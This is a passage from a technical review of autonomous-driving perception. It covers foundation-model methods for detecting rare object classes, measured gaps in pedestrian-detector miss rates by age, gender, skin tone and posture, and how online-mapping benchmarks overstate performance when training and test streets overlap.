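Foundation models also introduce errors. OWLv2 produced so many false alarms for debris that the researchers did not prompt it for that class, which leaves debris without camera proposals. In one nuScenes scene, OWLv2 correctly identified an emergency vehicle that the lidar-only detector mistook for a car, but FOMO-3D's final output did not keep the correct label.

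FOMO-3D is also far too slow to use while driving. Metric3Dv2 takes 1.59 seconds per image, and OWLv2 takes 0.83 seconds for each of two crops per image. Processing images from the six nuScenes cameras one at a time would therefore take almost 20 seconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 260 metres in that time. Yang and colleagues recommend the system for labelling recordings offline, and suggest training smaller, faster models to imitate the foundation models.

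### Language guidance for camera-only detectors

SemLT3D does much of that work during training. It extends StreamPETR, a detector that uses only cameras, with help from CLIP, a foundation model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. It works as follows:

1. The detector starts with a set of queries, each a list of numbers that stands for a possible object, and fills them with information from all the cameras.
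2. A router compares each query with CLIP's representation of every class name. It then sends the query to two of four small networks, called experts, so that related classes tend to share experts. A fifth network processes every query.
3. During training, the software cuts each labelled object out of the photographs and uses CLIP to measure how similar the picture is to each class name. It penalises the detector if the matching query has a different pattern of similarities.
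4. An additional training loss pulls each query towards the name of its correct class.

The penalty in the third step is

$$L_{\mathrm{KD}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \mathrm{KL}\left(S_g^{s},\,S_g^{t}\right),$$

where $G$ is the number of matched objects, $S_g^{t}$ contains CLIP's similarities for object $g$, $S_g^{s}$ contains the detector's, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A picture of a police officer may resemble "construction worker" a little and "bus" hardly at all, so this gives the detector more information than the correct label alone. It is a form of distillation, like the teacher and student networks that Cho and colleagues used, but here the teacher has learned from a much wider range of images.

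The detector does not need to run CLIP on camera images while driving, and it is only about 9 per cent slower than StreamPETR. The table shows the mean AP on nuScenes after adding different parts of the method, with ResNet-50 processing the images.

| Version | Common | Medium | Rare | All 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 53.3 | 28.5 | 3.2 | 27.0 |
| With CLIP distillation only | 49.6 | 32.1 | 5.8 | 28.3 |
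| With experts and ordinary routing | 51.5 | 30.7 | 0.3 | 26.4 |
| With experts and language-guided routing | 51.7 | 32.2 | 2.3 | 27.5 |
| With guided experts and distillation | 49.5 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 28.6 |
| Full SemLT3D | 50.9 | 34.6 | 6.0 | 29.6 |

Distillation produced most of the gain on rare classes. Ordinary experts reduced the rare-class score to nearly zero, probably because each expert trained on even fewer rare examples. Language guidance recovered much of that loss, but the score was still below StreamPETR's. The experts helped with rare classes only when combined with distillation.

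The loss on common classes, which Vo and colleagues call marginal, was 2.4 points, almost as large as the 2.8-point gain on rare classes. Medium classes improved by 6.0 points and account for most of the overall gain.

The researchers also tried eight experts, with each query going to one of them. That version scored 8.6 on rare classes and 28.2 overall. They preferred the version with four experts, which scored higher overall but only 6.0 on rare classes. A team that cared most about rare road users might well choose the version with eight.

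With a much stronger image network, SemLT3D scored 62.1 on common classes and 20.8 on rare ones. Vo and colleagues don't report StreamPETR's score with the same network, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from SemLT3D. On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, SemLT3D raised a different detector's mean AP over 26 classes from 24.4 to 25.9, but the paper doesn't break this result down by rarity.

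Comparisons between camera-only and lidar detectors are also slightly biased against camera-only detectors. Fong and colleagues point out that some labelled objects in nuScenes are visible to lidar or radar but not to any camera, and missing them lowers a camera-only detector's score.

### Matched images and lidar points

VERIA, from KAIST and Naver Labs, creates new training examples instead of changing the detector. It produces a picture and matching lidar points for each object, in six steps:

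1. A vision-language model names a type of object within the class, such as a bulldozer or a crane, and supplies a description and realistic dimensions.
2. The software chooses a position in a recorded scene, and an image generator paints the object into the photograph there, so that it fits the surroundings.
3. A vision-language model checks whether the object is of the right type, whether its size and placement are plausible, and whether the picture has visible faults. Only objects that pass all three checks go on to the next step.
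4. Another model estimates the distance of each pixel. The software scales the object to the expected height and converts it into the pattern of points that the car's lidar would record.
5. A geometric check keeps the object only if it has at least five points and each dimension is within 50 per cent of the expected value.
6. The software inserts the object into the photograph and the lidar data, and removes any background points that it would hide.

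If an excavator is expected to be six metres long, the geometric check accepts lengths from three to nine metres. It mainly rejects objects that appear too long because of errors in estimated distance.

Lee and colleagues generated 550,098 candidates for nuScenes, and 71 to 77 per cent passed both sets of checks. They tried two vision-language models as the image checker. One accepted 81 per cent of the pictures and the other 92 per cent, so passing the check does not guarantee that a picture is correct.

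The table gives AP on nuScenes, averaged over three training runs. The ranges cover four versions of VERIA with different checkers and distance models. The lidar detector is CenterPoint, and the lidar-camera detector is BEVFusion.

| Class | Lidar, pasted objects | Lidar, VERIA | Lidar and cameras, baseline | Lidar and cameras, VERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction vehicle | 21.9 | 23.2–24.8 | 28.4 | 30.1–31.3 |
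| Motorcycle | 68.7 | 69.3–69.7 | 69.9 | 71.8–73.2 |
| Bicycle | 57.1 | 58.1–59.9 | 54.0 | 58.8–60.3 |
| Mean of all ten classes | 62.5 | 62.9–63.2 | 64.4 | 65.7–66.2 |

When the detector used only lidar, VERIA worked better than simple pasting but only about as well as two earlier methods that build 3D models of objects and simulate their lidar points. It helped more when the detector also used cameras, perhaps partly because most earlier methods cannot supply matching images, so the baseline was easier to beat. Performance on common classes stayed about the same.

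The checks provide much of the benefit. Without them, one version's AP for bicycles with lidar alone fell from 58.1 to 55.9, which is worse than pasting real bicycles. With lidar and cameras, the same version's AP for construction vehicles fell from 31.3 to 28.4, the same as the baseline, while bicycles kept more than half of their gain.

VERIA also seems to add the variety that pasting lacks. Lee and colleagues found that its synthetic bicycles covered about 90 per cent of the range of real bicycles in nuScenes, compared with 79 and 66 per cent for the two earlier methods.

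The three classes that VERIA augments are rare only by the standards of the ten-class benchmark. Each has more than 11,000 boxes, about ten times as many as strollers have. The same steps could produce strollers or ambulances, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. On Lyft, they augmented only bicycles and motorcycles. With lidar alone, AP rose from 5.1 to at most 6.3 for bicycles and from 4.4 to at most 5.5 for motorcycles, while AP for cars was about 36.

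### The gap after the improvements

Foundation models clearly improve detection of rare classes, but in these results rare classes still score far below common ones. The gap is 52 points for FOMO-3D, compared with 66 for its lidar-only version. SemLT3D narrows the gap from 50 to 45 points, but almost half of that reduction comes from its lower score on common classes. With VERIA, construction vehicles score at most 31, while pedestrians score about 87.

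Larger foundation models would probably narrow the gap further. When Vo and colleagues switched to a larger version of CLIP, the rare score rose from 6.0 to 8.1, although the common score fell by 1.4 points. Scores this low depend on few distinct objects, and neither they nor Yang and colleagues report how much their results vary between training runs.

None of the three studies reports class-by-class robustness to bad weather or sensor faults. Vo and colleagues tested SemLT3D on images with simulated snow and reduced colour and found that it outperformed StreamPETR in every condition, but they report only the detector's overall performance. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report such tests.

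The original *nuScenes* paper also gives only averages for rain and darkness. PointPillars' mAP was 36 per cent lower at night than on the whole validation set, and two camera-based detectors lost 55 and 58 per cent. Rain had much less effect, but any scene with raindrops on the windscreen counts as rainy, even if the rain has stopped.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that darkness or a dirty lens could impair detection of rare objects more than detection of cars and adults. They trained a version of FOMO-3D whose refinement stage used no camera features. It scored 3.8 points lower than the full version on common classes and 20.9 points lower on rare ones. That version had adapted to the missing information during training, so the experiment does not show what happens when a camera fails on the road. Testing the effect of poor visibility would require scoring each class separately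 at night and in rain, and nuScenes has too few different ambulances, and probably too few strollers, for a reliable answer.

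## Which pedestrians are missed more often

Most benchmarks, including nuScenes, score pedestrians as a single class. Since 2019 researchers have measured how error rates within that class differ by age, gender and skin tone, and more recently by posture. Some of these groups are rare in road data, but people in them may also be shorter or harder to see, so a higher error rate does not prove that rarity is the cause.

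### Equal miss rates and equal numbers

Most of these studies treat a detector as fair if it has the same miss rate for every group. For a group $g$, the miss rate is

$$\mathrm{MR}_g = \frac{\mathrm{FN}_g}{\mathrm{TP}_g+\mathrm{FN}_g},$$

where $\mathrm{TP}_g$ is the number of people in the group that the detector finds and $\mathrm{FN}_g$ is the number it misses. Researchers call the difference between two groups' miss rates the equal opportunity difference.

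Equal representation means that each group has the same number of examples in the training data, or the same share as in the population. A detector trained on as many children as adults could still miss more children, because a child takes up less of the image. People in bright yellow coats may be easy to detect even if they are rare in the data.

Under the miss-rate definition, a detector that misses half of all adults and half of all children is fair, but it is more dangerous to both groups than one that misses 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children. The definition also ignores false alarms, because an object mistaken for a pedestrian, such as a lamp post, doesn't belong to any age or gender group.

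### Age, gender and darkness

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested four general object detectors and four specialised pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from CityPersons, BDD100K, and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Their study, *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

Two annotators independently judged each person's age group and gender, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so the test leaves out the hardest cases. The labels cover 19,524 adults but only 591 children. A person counted as detected if the detector's box overlapped the true one by more than half.

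On average, the detectors missed 43.89 per cent of children and 23.75 per cent of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The table gives each detector's miss rate in per cent. The adult figures come from a random 80 per cent of the adults.

| Detector | Type | Adults | Children | Children's rate divided by adults' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | General | 12.68 | 42.47 | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.25 | 44.33 | 3.1 |
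| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.20 | 26.06 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.07 | 26.57 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.35 | 53.47 | 1.5 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.51 | 50.42 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.18 | 46.53 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.40 | 61.25 | 1.4 |

Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest children but had the largest ratio of child to adult miss rates. CSP, which had the smallest gap, missed half of the children.

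Women's and men's miss rates differed by only 1.19 percentage points overall, but the gap was larger at night. In an early draft of the study, the average miss rates by day were 20.03 per cent for women and 20.15 per cent for men. At night they were 40.05 and 36.55 per cent, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. The revised paper also reports that the gap widens in poor light. Women are shorter on average, but height alone can't explain a gap that appears only at night, because the height difference is the same by day.

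The age gap rose from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night. EuroCity's night images contain only 68 labelled children, so their miss rate is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The increase could therefore be due to chance, but the gap itself is much too large and consistent to be explained that way.

The evidence from rain is weaker still. The age gap was 21.28 points in dry weather and 21.57 in rain, but in rain it was no longer statistically significant for three of the four pedestrian detectors. A small sample is a simpler explanation for this than Li and colleagues' suggestion that rain may slightly reduce the bias. All the children's miss rates in rain are multiples of 5 per cent, which fits a sample of about 20 children, too few to confirm most differences of this size.

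Li and colleagues propose brightening images and raising their contrast to reduce the gaps, partly because the gaps were smallest at the highest of three contrast levels. However, the gap between adults and children was 18.08 points at the highest contrast and 18.32 at the lowest, so raising contrast alone would probably do little to narrow it.

### The disputed skin-tone gap

The study's later versions no longer support its best-known claim. In the early draft, the detectors missed 38.58 per cent of darker-skinned people and 31.05 per cent of lighter-skinned ones, a gap of about 7.5 percentage points. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* repeated that finding, but the gap in the revision is only 0.44 points.

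YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for almost all of the original gap. Each missed 38.78 per cent of darker-skinned people, while YOLOX missed 8.08 per cent of lighter-skinned people and RetinaNet missed 10.76 per cent. The average gap across the other six detectors was about 0.2 percentage points. In the revised results, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss no more than 5.3 per cent of darker-skinned people at any contrast level.

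Between the draft and the revision, the miss rates for children changed for all four general detectors but for none of the four pedestrian detectors, so Li and colleagues evidently ran or scored the general detectors again. The most likely reason seems to be an error in the first evaluation, because in the draft YOLOX and RetinaNet missed exactly the same number of darker-skinned people, 306 out of 789. Li and colleagues didn't update every sentence to match the new results, and *Unveiling the Blind Spots* still lists skin tone among the significant biases just before it gives the gap as 0.44 points.

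The skin-tone labels came from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern had workers sort pedestrians in BDD100K by the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale of how skin reacts to sunlight, and grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker. They then tested eight detectors on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, whom they had labelled themselves. The table gives AP under two rules for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one.

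| Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |

The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. Overlap is the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If a person is 150 pixels tall and the predicted box is the right size but 30 pixels too low, the overlap is 67 per cent, which is enough for the looser rule but not the stricter one. The car would still have detected the person, though its estimate of their distance might be wrong.

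Li and colleagues also required a 50 per cent overlap, so their revised result agrees with that of Wilson and colleagues. In *New study finds AV tech less likely to detect darker-skinned pedestrians*, McGinnis (2020) wrote that the 2019 result showed detection to be five points less accurate for darker-skinned pedestrians. This matches the gap in AP averaged over ten overlap rules (59.2 against 54.6), but readers could easily take it to mean that detectors miss five more people in every hundred.

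The larger gap, in box accuracy, is also uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that their AP could be wrong by 17 points for darker-skinned people and by 8 points for lighter-skinned people. They would have needed about 4,000 and 12,000 people, respectively, to confirm a five-point gap. However, they note that the gap appeared with many models and training settings, and on the larger training set.

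Labelling was also difficult, because annotators often disagreed about small figures and an annotator sometimes labelled the same person differently on different days. Wilson and colleagues therefore kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, which excluded most distant pedestrians. The gap may also depend on how boxes are drawn. Boxes in BDD100K often include an umbrella or suitcase, while those in COCO, the set of everyday photographs used to train the eight detectors, generally don't. For one detector design, the gap at 75 per cent overlap was 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K.

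The gap between lighter- and darker-skinned people grew to 12.5 points when the researchers removed those who were partly hidden, so occlusion does not explain it. Darkness doesn't seem to explain it either. At night, a detector trained on BDD100K did better on darker-skinned people, although there were only 15 of them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 study for 2.8 per cent lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light, but 2.8 points was that detector's gap across all conditions.

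Other differences between the groups' street scenes could still contribute. *ICON²* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) offers a general method for accounting for such differences. It takes conditions known to hinder detectors, such as crowds and occlusion, measures how strongly each is associated with a group, and controls for the most likely confounders before estimating bias. The paper applied this method to income in BDD100K, so its results do not settle the question of skin tone.

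McGinnis objects that Wilson and colleagues did not use carmakers' own datasets. The same objection applies to Li and colleagues, who also used public images. Neither study can show whether a particular production car detects pedestrians of some skin tones less reliably than others.

### The effect of size and posture

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. Children tend to have smaller bounding boxes in the images, and so do the pedestrians that detectors miss. This fits their explanation, but it does not show how much of the 20-point gap would remain between children and adults of the same height in pixels.

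Even if size explained the whole gap, children would still be in more danger. Suppose a detector reliably finds people only once they are 60 pixels tall in the image, and a 1.75-metre adult reaches that height at a distance of 50 metres. A 1.05-metre child reaches it at 30 metres. A car at 30 miles per hour covers those 20 metres in 1.5 seconds, so it has that much less time to brake for the child.

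Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked at posture instead. They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, all more than 60 pixels tall. Human annotators had already marked 17 body joints on each person, and the researchers' software used them to classify the pose. The software counted legs as together if both knees were nearly straight and the legs close to parallel, which usually means the person is standing still. The table gives the average difference in miss rate at a confidence threshold of 0.25, so boxes with lower scores are discarded.

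| People missed more often | Share of the dataset | Compared with | Extra miss rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs together | 38.9% | Legs apart or knees bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight | 74.7% | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | 31.3% | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | 31.3% | Seen from behind | 6.3 |

People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so the last two gaps are probably the most dangerous. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only people taller than 110 pixels, no gap changed direction. The average differences by posture changed by less than 1.5 points, so size explains little of those differences.

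Visibility had a larger effect. When a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight, the miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for arm and shoulder joints and 4.7 for parts of the head. A parked car often hides the legs of a person behind it. But someone whose ankle is out of sight usually has other hidden joints, so the 21.1-point rise does not isolate the effect of one joint.

Miss rates from the two studies are not directly comparable because they depend heavily on the confidence threshold. MGAN, which both studies tested, missed 15 per cent of people in the posture study with no threshold and 47 per cent with a threshold of 0.75.

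### How much rarity explains

The posture results are evidence against a simple link between rarity and misses. Straight elbows are three times as common as bent ones, yet detectors miss people with straight elbows more often. Pedestrians seen from behind are slightly rarer than those seen from the side but easier to detect. However, these proportions come from the test images, and the detectors were trained on other datasets, where the proportions may differ.

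To check whether imbalance in the data affects the age gap, Li and colleagues randomly removed up to 80 per cent of the adults from the test images, but did not retrain the detectors. The gap hardly changed, and they conclude that it is robust to the make-up of the data. But a random sample of adults should have about the same miss rate as all of them, so this check can't show whether the detectors were trained on too few children.

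Wilson and colleagues retrained a detector on labels in which lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by about 3.5 to 1, and so had more influence on the average loss. To offset this, they multiplied the weight of darker-skinned people in part of the loss by up to ten. At triple weight, AP at 75 per cent overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The reweighting was useful for both groups, but it narrowed the gap only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, and larger weights did not narrow it further. The smaller group's low weight therefore seems to explain little of the gap, though a shortage of varied examples could still contribute.

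More training on pedestrians can also narrow one gap and widen another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a small general detector, on CityPersons. Its overall miss rate at a confidence threshold of 0.75 fell from 62.0 to 56.8 per cent. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Gap in miss rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together, compared with apart or bent | 12.6 | 6.8 |
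| Straight elbows, compared with bent | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Side view, compared with front | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Side view, compared with back | 7.7 | 11.5 |

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users*, Katare, Noguero and colleagues (2025) counted adult pedestrians as 21.61 per cent of the labels in nuScenes, bicycles as 2.46 per cent, motorcycles as 2.42 per cent and children as 0.28 per cent. Their totals differ from those in the dataset's data card. To address the rarity of some classes, they repeated images of those classes, removed some images of common ones, added rotated and mirrored copies, and weighted the loss for each class by the inverse of its share of the labels.

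Before scaling, those weights are about 4.6 for pedestrians, 40.7 for cyclists and 41.3 for motorcyclists. A child counted as a pedestrian gets the lowest of the three. If children had their own class, the same formula would give them a weight of about 357. The choice of classes therefore matters as much as the formula, and balancing the three broad classes could reduce children's influence on training.

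Katare and colleagues report that their methods raised the nuScenes detection score from 80.6 to 83.7 per cent for one network and from 83.8 to 87.1 per cent for another. Half of this score comes from mean average precision and half from measures such as errors in position and size. The score can rise because the boxes around already detected people became more accurate, so the increase is not evidence that the miss rate for children fell.

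These results suggest that size causes much of the age gap, and that posture and visibility separately cause other gaps. Children have the largest gap, but it is still unknown how much of it comes from their rarity in training data. Researchers could measure this by training the same detector on datasets with different numbers of children, then comparing its miss rates for children and adults of equal height in the image.

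### Wheelchairs and other mobility aids

None of these studies gives a miss rate for wheelchair users or people with walking frames, crutches or white canes. Li and colleagues left out disability because annotators cannot identify it consistently from a vehicle's camera. That reason is sound for hearing loss and poor sight, but it applies less to wheelchairs, which annotators can usually see.

The posture study may even hide the problem. Its software classes anyone with a clearly bent knee as walking, which would normally include a seated wheelchair user. Katare and colleagues count 2,281 labels for people on "personal mobility devices", but in nuScenes this category covers devices such as skateboards and kick scooters, and wheelchairs have a separate label.

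Public datasets also contain too few wheelchair users to reliably estimate how often detectors miss them. If a detector misses 20 per cent of wheelchair users, researchers would need data on about 250 different people to measure that rate to within five percentage points. The 503 wheelchair bounding boxes in nuScenes could come from as few as 13 wheelchairs.

Much of the concern about mobility aids rests on argument instead of measurement. *The Future of Pedestrian Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019) points out that most research on how pedestrians and automated vehicles interact assumes an able-bodied pedestrian. A model based on able-bodied pedestrians might wrongly predict how someone in a wheelchair will cross the road, even if the detector found that person every time.

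*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a traffic light with a thermal detector for people with walking impairments, visual impairments or a "mobility burden". The light stays green longer if one of them is on the crossing, by up to three seconds for someone with a mobility burden. Success at the crossing would not show that a car could detect the same people, because a car's detector has to find them at changing distances and against changing backgrounds, while the traffic light's detector is fixed and covers a single crossing.

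### From missed images to missed people

Li, Wilson, Khoshkdahan and their colleagues all tested detectors on stored camera images, and none tested a complete driving system. As with signs, a tracker can make up for some images in which the detector misses a pedestrian, and lidar and radar may detect someone the cameras miss.

Suppose a car records five images of a pedestrian and misses are independent. At the average rates Li and colleagues measured, the detector would miss a child in all five images 1.6 per cent of the time and an adult 0.08 per cent of the time. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 1.5, but the child would be about 22 times as likely as the adult to be missed, compared with less than twice as likely in a single image.

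In practice, the five chances to detect the child are not independent, because a parked car that hides a child's legs in one image probably hides them in the next. The timing of the first detection also matters, because a car that detects a child only five metres ahead may be unable to stop.

Lidar works in the dark and does not depend on visible skin colour, so it could reduce some of these gaps. But it can't detect a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car, and it gets fewer points from a small body. Yang and colleagues' detector, which combines lidar and cameras, still did much worse on children than on adults.

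### Official pedestrian-braking tests

Braking tests measure safety more directly than detection scores do, because the car has to detect the person and brake in time. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued in 2024, tests adult mannequins in daylight and darkness, but tests a child mannequin, which runs out from behind parked cars, only in daylight. Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, also uses adult and child dummies and includes scenes in darkness. Neither the US standard nor Euro NCAP's 2023 protocol includes a wheelchair or walking frame.

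These programmes test cars with human drivers in a small number of fixed scenes, and a pass does not give a miss rate for children or adults. The US tests also do not include children in the dark, so a car can meet the US standard without having to brake for one. The detectors in the early draft by Li and colleagues missed 68.49 per cent of children in the dark.

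## Reading lanes and road layouts in unfamiliar places

A driving system also has to locate lanes, pedestrian crossings and the edges of the road. Its training data may contain thousands of lane lines but cover only a few districts, so a scene is often rare because of its location. A system deployed in a new part of a city will encounter junctions that are not in its training data.

### How online mapping works

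In online mapping, a network draws a map of the road around the car from its current sensor data. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three stages. An encoder extracts features from the camera images, a second module projects them onto a top-down grid of the road, and a decoder outputs the map. Each map element has a class (lane divider, pedestrian crossing or road boundary) and an ordered list of points. The map usually covers 60 by 30 metres.

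Average precision works as it does for 3D boxes, except that the scoring software compares lines instead of box centres. For a predicted line $P$ and a real line $Q$, each a set of points, it calculates the Chamfer distance, usually in this form:

$$d(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q}\lVert p-q\rVert+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\min_{p\in P}\lVert q-p\rVert\right).$$

This is the average distance from a point on one line to the nearest point on the other. A prediction is correct if the distance is below a threshold, and mAP is the mean over thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and over the three classes.

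The loosest threshold, 1.5 metres, accepts errors large enough to put a car partly in the next lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the network draws both lane lines 1.2 metres too far left, they still count as correct, but a car centred between them would be 0.4 metres into the next lane.

### The same streets in training and test

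nuScenes and Argoverse 2 are split into training, validation and test sets by driving sequence. This is reasonable for detecting cars and pedestrians, which have usually moved by the next drive, but it allows the same stretch of road to appear in both training and test data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 79.4 per cent of validation locations and 85.5 per cent of test locations in nuScenes lay within 5 metres of a training location. In Argoverse 2, which covers about 17 square kilometres compared with 5 for nuScenes, the figures were 45.0 and 41.9 per cent.

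A network can therefore score well by recognising a building or a sign and reproducing the map that went with it in training. In one nuScenes example, a model called MapTR drew a side branch of the road that was not visible in any of the camera images, and a lane divider behind trucks and barriers. MapTR only uses images from a single moment, so it could not have got either of them from earlier frames.

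Lilja and colleagues re-split both datasets so that training, validation and test data came from different streets in the same cities, then retrained the models. MapTRv2, a later version of MapTR, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. On average, the models dropped by more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2.

A second experiment makes memorisation a better explanation than harder test streets. The researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the usual split, where training and test streets overlap, but by at most 0.7 points on separate streets.

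Scores fell further when the training and test data came from different cities or city districts. In this setting, MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

### Newer models on separate streets

Results for DAMap (2025), AugMapNet (2026) and MapLightning (2026) show the same pattern. The table gives the validation mAP that Zheng and colleagues report, using the separate streets that Lilja and colleagues chose. The 72.7 above seems to be a test-set score.

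| Model | nuScenes, usual split | nuScenes, separate streets | Argoverse 2, usual split | Argoverse 2, separate streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 26.7 | 67.4 | 53.1 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 52.7 |
| DAMap | 62.8 | 25.5 | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| AugMapNet | 63.6 | 27.5 | 58.8 | 52.1 |
| MapLightning | 77.7 | 35.3 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

The usual nuScenes split is also a poor guide to which model is better. MapTracker leads AugMapNet by 12.5 points on the usual split, but the two tie on separate streets. MapLightning leads MapTracker by only 1.6 points on the usual split, but by 7.8 on separate streets. A team that relied on the usual split would overrate MapTracker and might see little reason to adopt MapLightning.

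When a model is tested on streets separate from the training streets, its score depends on which streets are used. MapLightning scores 45.8 instead of 35.3 on another split of nuScenes, in which 2.1 per cent of validation locations lie close to a training location. This overlap is too small to explain the ten-point difference, so the validation streets in that split are probably easier.

The 5-metre rule also understates how much road two locations share. If a car's map extends 60 metres along the road, the map from a location 10 metres further on covers 50 of the same metres. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces the KITScenes dataset, which keeps training locations at least 40 metres from validation locations and 50 metres from test locations. The test maps are withheld, so nobody can train on them.

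In *AerialFusionMapNet*, Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) tested one trained model that combines camera images with stored aerial photographs. They sorted the 6,019 frames of the usual nuScenes validation set by how much of the surrounding area appeared in training. The model scored 87.2 on the 5,295 frames from familiar areas and 54.0 on the 283 from unfamiliar ones. With a larger map of 100 by 50 metres, the scores were 90.1 and 39.3.

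The overall score for the smaller map was 84.4. The unfamiliar frames make up less than 5 per cent of the set. They probably come from only about seven drives, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### Lane detection by type of scene

A road can also be hard to read because of what is on it. CULane, a 2018 benchmark, tests networks on the simpler task of marking lane lines in single-camera images. *GFSR* (2026) reports that it contains 133,235 frames from more than 55 hours of driving by six vehicles, and *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) gives the test set as 34,680 of those frames. The benchmark scores normal driving and eight difficult types of scene separately. Its scoring software treats each line as a band 30 pixels wide and usually counts a predicted line as correct if its band overlaps the true one by at least half.

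The table shows results from *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026) for ERFNet-CDO, a network for low-power computers in cars. The paper gives no figures for dazzle, so its share in the table is the total minus the shares of the other categories.

| Scene | Share of frames (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.7 | 92.3 |
| Crowded | 23.4 | 73.6 |
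| Night | 20.3 | 70.3 |
| No visible lines | 11.7 | 47.8 |
| Crossroads | 9.0 | no F1 (2,472 false lines) |
| Shadow | 2.7 | 74.8 |
| Arrows on the road | 2.6 | 87.9 |
| Dazzle | 1.4 | not reported |
| Curves | 1.2 | 68.6 |

Roads without visible lines are almost ten times as common as curves, the rarest scenes, but score 21 points lower. Scenes with arrows are also rare, yet only normal driving scores higher than they do. Without visible lines, the network has to infer the lanes from the kerbs and the other traffic, which is difficult however many examples it has trained on. Jiang and colleagues' distinction between rare and hard objects therefore applies to roads as well, at least if the training frames contain these scenes in similar proportions.

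A stronger model gives similar evidence on dazzle. *DiffusionLane* (2025) reports a best overall score of 81.3 per cent, and one version scored 74.8 on dazzle and 76.8 at night. Night scenes are more than 14 times as common as dazzle scenes, but the scores differ by only two points.

Here too, an overall gain can hide a loss on one type of scene. CDO, the training method in the table, raised ERFNet's overall score from 73.5 to 74.9 per cent. But false lines rose from 2,103 to 2,472 at crossroads, where the benchmark has no lane lines and counts only false ones.

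CULane does not show how much these scores depend on familiar streets. *GFSR* removed nearly identical frames from the training set to reduce overfitting, but the same street can still appear in both training and test data.

### Bad weather and sensor faults on unfamiliar roads

Most tests of how disturbances affect online mapping use familiar streets. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MapBench, which applies simulated disturbances to the usual nuScenes validation set. The camera tests cover eight types of disturbance, including snow, fog, low light, motion blur and lost cameras, each at three strengths. Camera-only models kept between 41 and 57 per cent of their ordinary mAP on average. Snow reduced performance most because it hid the road markings.

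The choice of data augmentation also affected how much of its ordinary score MapTR kept under disturbance. Rotating or mirroring the training images slightly raised the ordinary score but lowered the share kept from 41.1 per cent to 38.1 and 38.7 per cent respectively. Varying brightness and colour raised the share to 49.3 per cent.

In *ReSMap*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the MapBench camera tests on both familiar and separate streets. The table shows three models' average mAP under disturbance, which is each model's ordinary mAP multiplied by the share it kept. ReSMap adds stored satellite images to the camera input.

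| Model and inputs | Familiar streets, clear images | Familiar streets, disturbed images | Separate streets, clear images | Separate streets, disturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTracker, cameras | 76.1 | 52.6 | 40.3 | 26.5 |
| MapTRv2, cameras and lidar | 69.0 | 55.7 | 36.6 | 32.0 |
| ReSMap, cameras and satellite | 84.9 | 80.1 | 54.9 | 49.8 |

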